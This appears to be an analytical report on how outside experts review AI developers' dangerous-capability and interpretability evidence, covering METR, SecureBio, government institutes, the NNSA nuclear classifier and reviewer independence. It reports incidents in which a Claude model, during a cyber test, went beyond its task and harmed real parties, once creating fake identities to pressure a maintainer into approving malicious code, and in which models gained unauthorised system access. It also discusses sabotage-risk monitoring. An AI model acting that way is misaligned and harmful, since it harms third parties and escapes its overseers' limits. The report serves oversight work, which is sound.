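Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of labels are wrong and the locksmith approves 95 percent of the correct ones. If the locksmith sees the full passages and approves 30 percent of the wrong labels, 3.4 percent of the approved labels are wrong. If the locksmith sees only summaries and approves 90 percent of the wrong labels, 9.5 percent of the approved labels are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review. In the second case, a developer could truthfully report that a specialist had approved its labels, even though the review had barely reduced the share that were wrong.

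A developer can show everything to a few reviewers and let them tell the public how much they saw. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text in its pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* and published a synopsis of Anthropic's case and redactions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages that the public version omits and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence.

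Readers then know which conclusions they can't check, but they still have to trust METR on them. For labels about viruses, the reviewers would also have to include people who know the relevant virology.

Reviewers may need privacy as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluators lack adequate privacy. A virologist who had to ask the developer for each extra passage would reveal which labels looked doubtful, and the developer could prepare a defence or answer more slowly. An enclave could help by running the virologist's own test passages without showing them to the developer.

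Abstract descriptions, which Claude recommended for the missing incident, can tell the public what kind of thing happened and how serious it was. They are less useful to a reviewer checking a label, because the details they omit may be the ones that distinguish one virus from another.

If a language model read the sensitive material, fewer people would see it, but outside reviewers may be unable to use one for this. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using a group of Claude agents to check every claim and statistic in a review of the biosecurity literature. This worked well until nearly every model Turner tried began refusing because of the subject. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, then checked the review by hand. A developer can lift such restrictions for its own staff, so an outside reviewer may have weaker tools than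 they do, as well as access to less material.

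## Who reviews dangerous-capability findings now, and what has been proposed

Several groups already examine evidence that AI models could help people cause serious harm. Developers' staff do most of this work. Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also test some models. The non-profits METR and SecureBio review developers' evidence or run their own tests. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous conversations.

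The table compares their work with Anthropic, the developer whose arrangements are best documented:

| Reviewer | Subject knowledge | Clearance | Access to model internals | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff and contractors | Biology and cyber teams, plus hired experts | Not generally required | Full for some staff | None | Anthropic decides |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Biology, cyber and national security | Available within government | Published exercises mostly test behaviour | No commercial tie, but developers choose to take part | Can publish their own reports |
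| NNSA | Nuclear weapons | Yes | Not needed for the filter | Government body, but helped build the filter | Method public, criteria private |
| METR | Evaluating AI models | Not in the published terms | Much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Unpaid, with social ties to AI companies | No veto under the newest terms, but some redactions |
| SecureBio | Biology | Not in its published practices | Mainly tests models' answers | Helped design some of Anthropic's tests | Reports summary scores |

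### The developer's own reviewers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes the company's internal process. Separate teams for biology, cyber and AI research test the model and summarise their findings in a report. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently criticises the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, and the chief executive receive both documents and decide which protections the model needs.

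Anthropic's internal stress-testing team can see more than almost any outsider. When Anthropic wrote its pilot risk report in 2025, the team read all the text left out of the public version and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. An Anthropic talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how the team checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. This shows that the team was willing to criticise the company, but it doesn't show what would happen if the team rejected a conclusion that a valuable release depended on.

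Specialists from outside the company also contribute to this evidence. *SecureBio*, part of an independent guide to the Claude Mythos Preview evaluations, reports that SecureBio, Deloitte and the research contractor Signature Science helped develop a set of long virology tasks. The test writers need to know virology, but they don't necessarily take part in the final decision.

That decision increasingly depends on judgement. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model scored so well on the tests meant to rule them out. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

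### Government institutes

The US and UK institutes have tested biological capabilities since at least 2024, when they jointly examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. (CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute.) The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the results alarming. With access to software for analysing biological data, the model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts on certain research tasks, and the institutes also found significant weaknesses in its safeguards. The institutes were therefore testing both what the model could do and how easily someone could get it to do so, which a hazard assessment needs to distinguish.

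The Opus 4.6 system card describes a more recent biology exercise, in which CAISI red-teamed the model for the capabilities that would require AI Safety Level 4, a stricter level of protection than the one Anthropic applied. The account takes up less than a page, so readers can learn from it that government specialists took part, but it has little room for the evidence they used. The card also includes a separate CAISI assessment of cyber capabilities and about two pages on the UK institute's tests of the model's alignment.

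The UK institute can publish findings that embarrass a developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In one case, it created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

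The institute reported the incident on 4 August 2026 and published a further independent report in October, alongside Anthropic's own. Readers can learn that a model used fake identities without learning how to attack anything. Publishing this much would be harder after a biology test, because an account of a model's best advice might have to include some of that advice.

According to Forkast, the AI framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, from federal security review. One such model is Evo 2, the DNA model with the feature for bacterial viruses. Open-weight models are the easiest for outside researchers to interpret, and outside specialists could check their internal labels most freely, because neither group needs permission to record every activation.

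### The nuclear classifier

Specialists with security clearances often can't explain their judgements to people without one. Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA is the clearest published example of a way around this. NNSA experts had been testing Claude models for nuclear risks since 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with them and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics like nuclear power, medicine and policy.

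Much of what the NNSA knows about nuclear weapons is classified, and Anthropic had promised to protect its users' privacy, so neither could share all its information with the other. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could read. These indicators are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and shared the results with the NNSA. The two then used the results to refine the classifier.

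In these tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on harmless prompts. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96 percent.

The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds, because the test was small. If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ harmless prompts, the highest false-alarm rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

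$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 harmless prompts, for example, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would produce many false alarms in real use. If 100 of a million conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. In a second step, Anthropic had a model summarise and compare groups of flagged conversations, which identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

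The partnership shows that specialists can sometimes pass on a usable criterion without the classified reasons for it. But the classifier sorted conversations, not features, so it is relevant to feature labels only by analogy. The NNSA's indicators help determine whether a text is worrying, which is close to the harm claim about a feature. They can't show whether the worrying content or the vocabulary that comes with it activates the feature. Anthropic's engineers also couldn't fully check the indicators, because the NNSA kept the evidence behind them to itself.

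### Outside reviewers with non-public evidence

METR's reviews show how much non-public evidence can change an outsider's opinion. In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

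METR's reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake. METR described its review, which used only Anthropic's internal report, as "relatively lightweight".

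A second case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that the research was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

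In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR had been more critical of the February report, which it did not think adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

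In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. Across these reviews, METR has mostly accepted that the risk was low but disputed how well Anthropic had shown it. Such criticism is useful because a conclusion that is correct but poorly supported may not hold for the next model.

Biology needs reviewers with different training. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, and adds rules of its own. It keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions it shares more widely. If a model does much better on the shared questions, it may have seen them during training. SecureBio also puts unusual marker text in its tests to detect leaks. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only overall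 scores, so the developer can't train the model to do well on particular questions.

SecureBio has also published a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. SecureBio's report describes an arrangement in which an outside assessor sees all the non-public data behind a risk determination, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes a conclusion. This would add the subject knowledge that METR's reviews of other risks did not require.

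### Employee-like access

METR's access has grown considerably in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic on the assessment of research speed. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

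The reviewers saw a great deal of non-public information, but Anthropic had the right to redact any of it from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

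Newer terms give METR more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have Anthropic equipment and workspace. Under the main terms, quoted in a Ukrainian report by Sizov (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

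The last category could matter for interpretability because labels on a model's features may reveal something about how the model works. Anthropic might therefore be able to treat some labels as details of the model's design, but the quoted terms leave this unclear.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It asks in particular that evaluators know how to assess advanced models, including how tests can mislead, and that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The first requirement is about expertise in AI, so a group could meet it without employing a virologist.

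### What these reviewers have done with internals

Of these reviewers, only the developer's own staff have a clear published record of using labels on model internals in safety assessments. At Anthropic, the labels have mostly concerned alignment. The February 2026 Risk Report lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" among its evidence on sabotage, but has no similar heading in either of its chapters on chemical and biological weapons.

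METR came close to this evidence when it reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6. But the published accounts of METR's reviews focus on whether the evidence supports the overall conclusion, which is different from checking whether individual labels are correct.

The Opus 4.6 system card links model internals to biology in one place. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with the model's awareness of being tested, and the tests they used included the biology questions in a benchmark called LAB-Bench. This can help show whether a model is hiding what it knows. However, a biologist has no special qualification to check whether those signals are correctly labelled as awareness of being tested.

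The medical experts who predicted the activity of 30 features and the psychologists who judged 723 features for personality did more of what checking a specialist label requires, but they did it in academic studies of harmless subjects. None of the government or non-profit exercises described here had a virologist or chemist check what a feature's label meant.

### Proposals for organising expert review

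The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers who should evaluate the most advanced AI models. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate, three years' work in a directly relevant field, and having designed a widely used evaluation method.

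Under the code, evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to a model's activations and to a version with as few safety restrictions as possible. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time to evaluate most risks. Its listed methods include "proxy" evaluations for classified material, which test something similar to the secret subject without revealing it.

Developers who sign the code also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. One applies if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The other applies if developers search early and can't find a suitable evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is realistic, given how few people are qualified to judge novel weapons, but it could excuse developers from outside review in the fields where such review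 is hardest to arrange.

The qualifications are also broad. The code gives a developer good reason to include someone with a doctorate in virology, but it doesn't ensure that this person knows the class of virus named in a particular label.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, focuses on how much confidence an audit deserves. It would have outsiders use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. It recommends the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

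These levels would help readers compare reviews, because "independent" can now describe both a short reading of a company's report and eleven weeks of work inside its offices. But an assurance level doesn't directly measure subject knowledge. Auditors who are very hard to deceive about a company's procedures could still approve a label that confused two similar viruses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how companies train their models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

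Other outsiders have asked for more review of chemical and biological risks. One group assessed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But the group objected that Anthropic had disclosed no preliminary outside assessment of the model's capabilities in these areas. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a nearly final version for other risks, such as the model acting autonomously. The assessors wanted Anthropic to consult more experts, develop new tests with outside groups and let a third party examine the non-public evidence before major releases.

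Using only public information, the assessors also found a possible flaw in the test of RNA design. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens. Those tokens would cost about $50 at the prices the assessors used, whereas two hours of a suitable scientist's time would cost at least $300. The assessors suspected that the model could have done better with a larger budget. A developer's own team could have noticed this too, but outside readers had less reason to accept the original set-up.

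### Cost, delay and leaks

Outside review takes a lot of skilled work. METR's assessment of research speed took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. That is about three times the illustrative 362 hours for checking 723 specialist labels, and it covered only one subject at one company. Leading developers can afford such work, but METR may not have enough staff to repeat it for every risk at every company.

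One exercise can cover several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. Using a common method across companies avoids repeating some of the work, though this would help less with feature labels, which differ from model to model.

Delay is another objection. METR published its second review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the mid-July date for which it assessed the models, so part of its conclusion was about the past. Requiring a review that takes this long before every release would slow developers considerably, but reviewing only after release can leave the public exposed to a mistake for months.

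One way to ease time pressure on external reviewers is to give them permanent access. Reviewers who already know a company's systems don't have to start again with each model, and they can examine training while it is still in progress. Permanent access also helps when documents change during a review. METR had to assess two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to change to match the later one. Internal reviews face time pressure too, and the Opus 4.6 system card has a section on keeping evaluations sound despite it.

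Giving more organisations access creates more places where something can go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards for testing, and they reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The incidents show how a safety test can itself cause harm, though they weren't leaks of confidential information.

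Anthropic considers operational security only part of the explanation, since the models also discounted the harm their actions might do. It changed its own practices in response, and the UK institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. These changes address the objection only for tests that run a model. Having a specialist read labels and passages creates a risk of leaks, but it can't accidentally release an agent onto the internet.

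### Capture by developers

The objection that outsiders may become too close to the companies they review is harder to answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw from an audit.

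Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its regulator away. That objection seems right about the present arrangement. Anthropic has committed to outside access, but it chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and it was able to drop the check on its computing power after the work began.

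METR's defence rests mostly on its conduct. It disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic on matters that could have embarrassed the company, including its weak monitoring. Someone at METR has previously argued that companies' unwillingness to share information limits outside review more than METR's capacity does. If so, a reviewer with fewer social ties to the company might be more independent but learn much less.

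METR's public criticism is reasonable evidence that it isn't simply doing what Anthropic wants. The criticism doesn't show how METR would behave if a finding threatened a release worth billions of dollars. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face has a stake in this because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But if a second group can repeat a test, the public has less need to trust the first group's relationship with the developer. Tests are hard to repeat in biology because SecureBio has good reasons to keep its questions private, and a second group would need its own biologists and access to the same restricted model.
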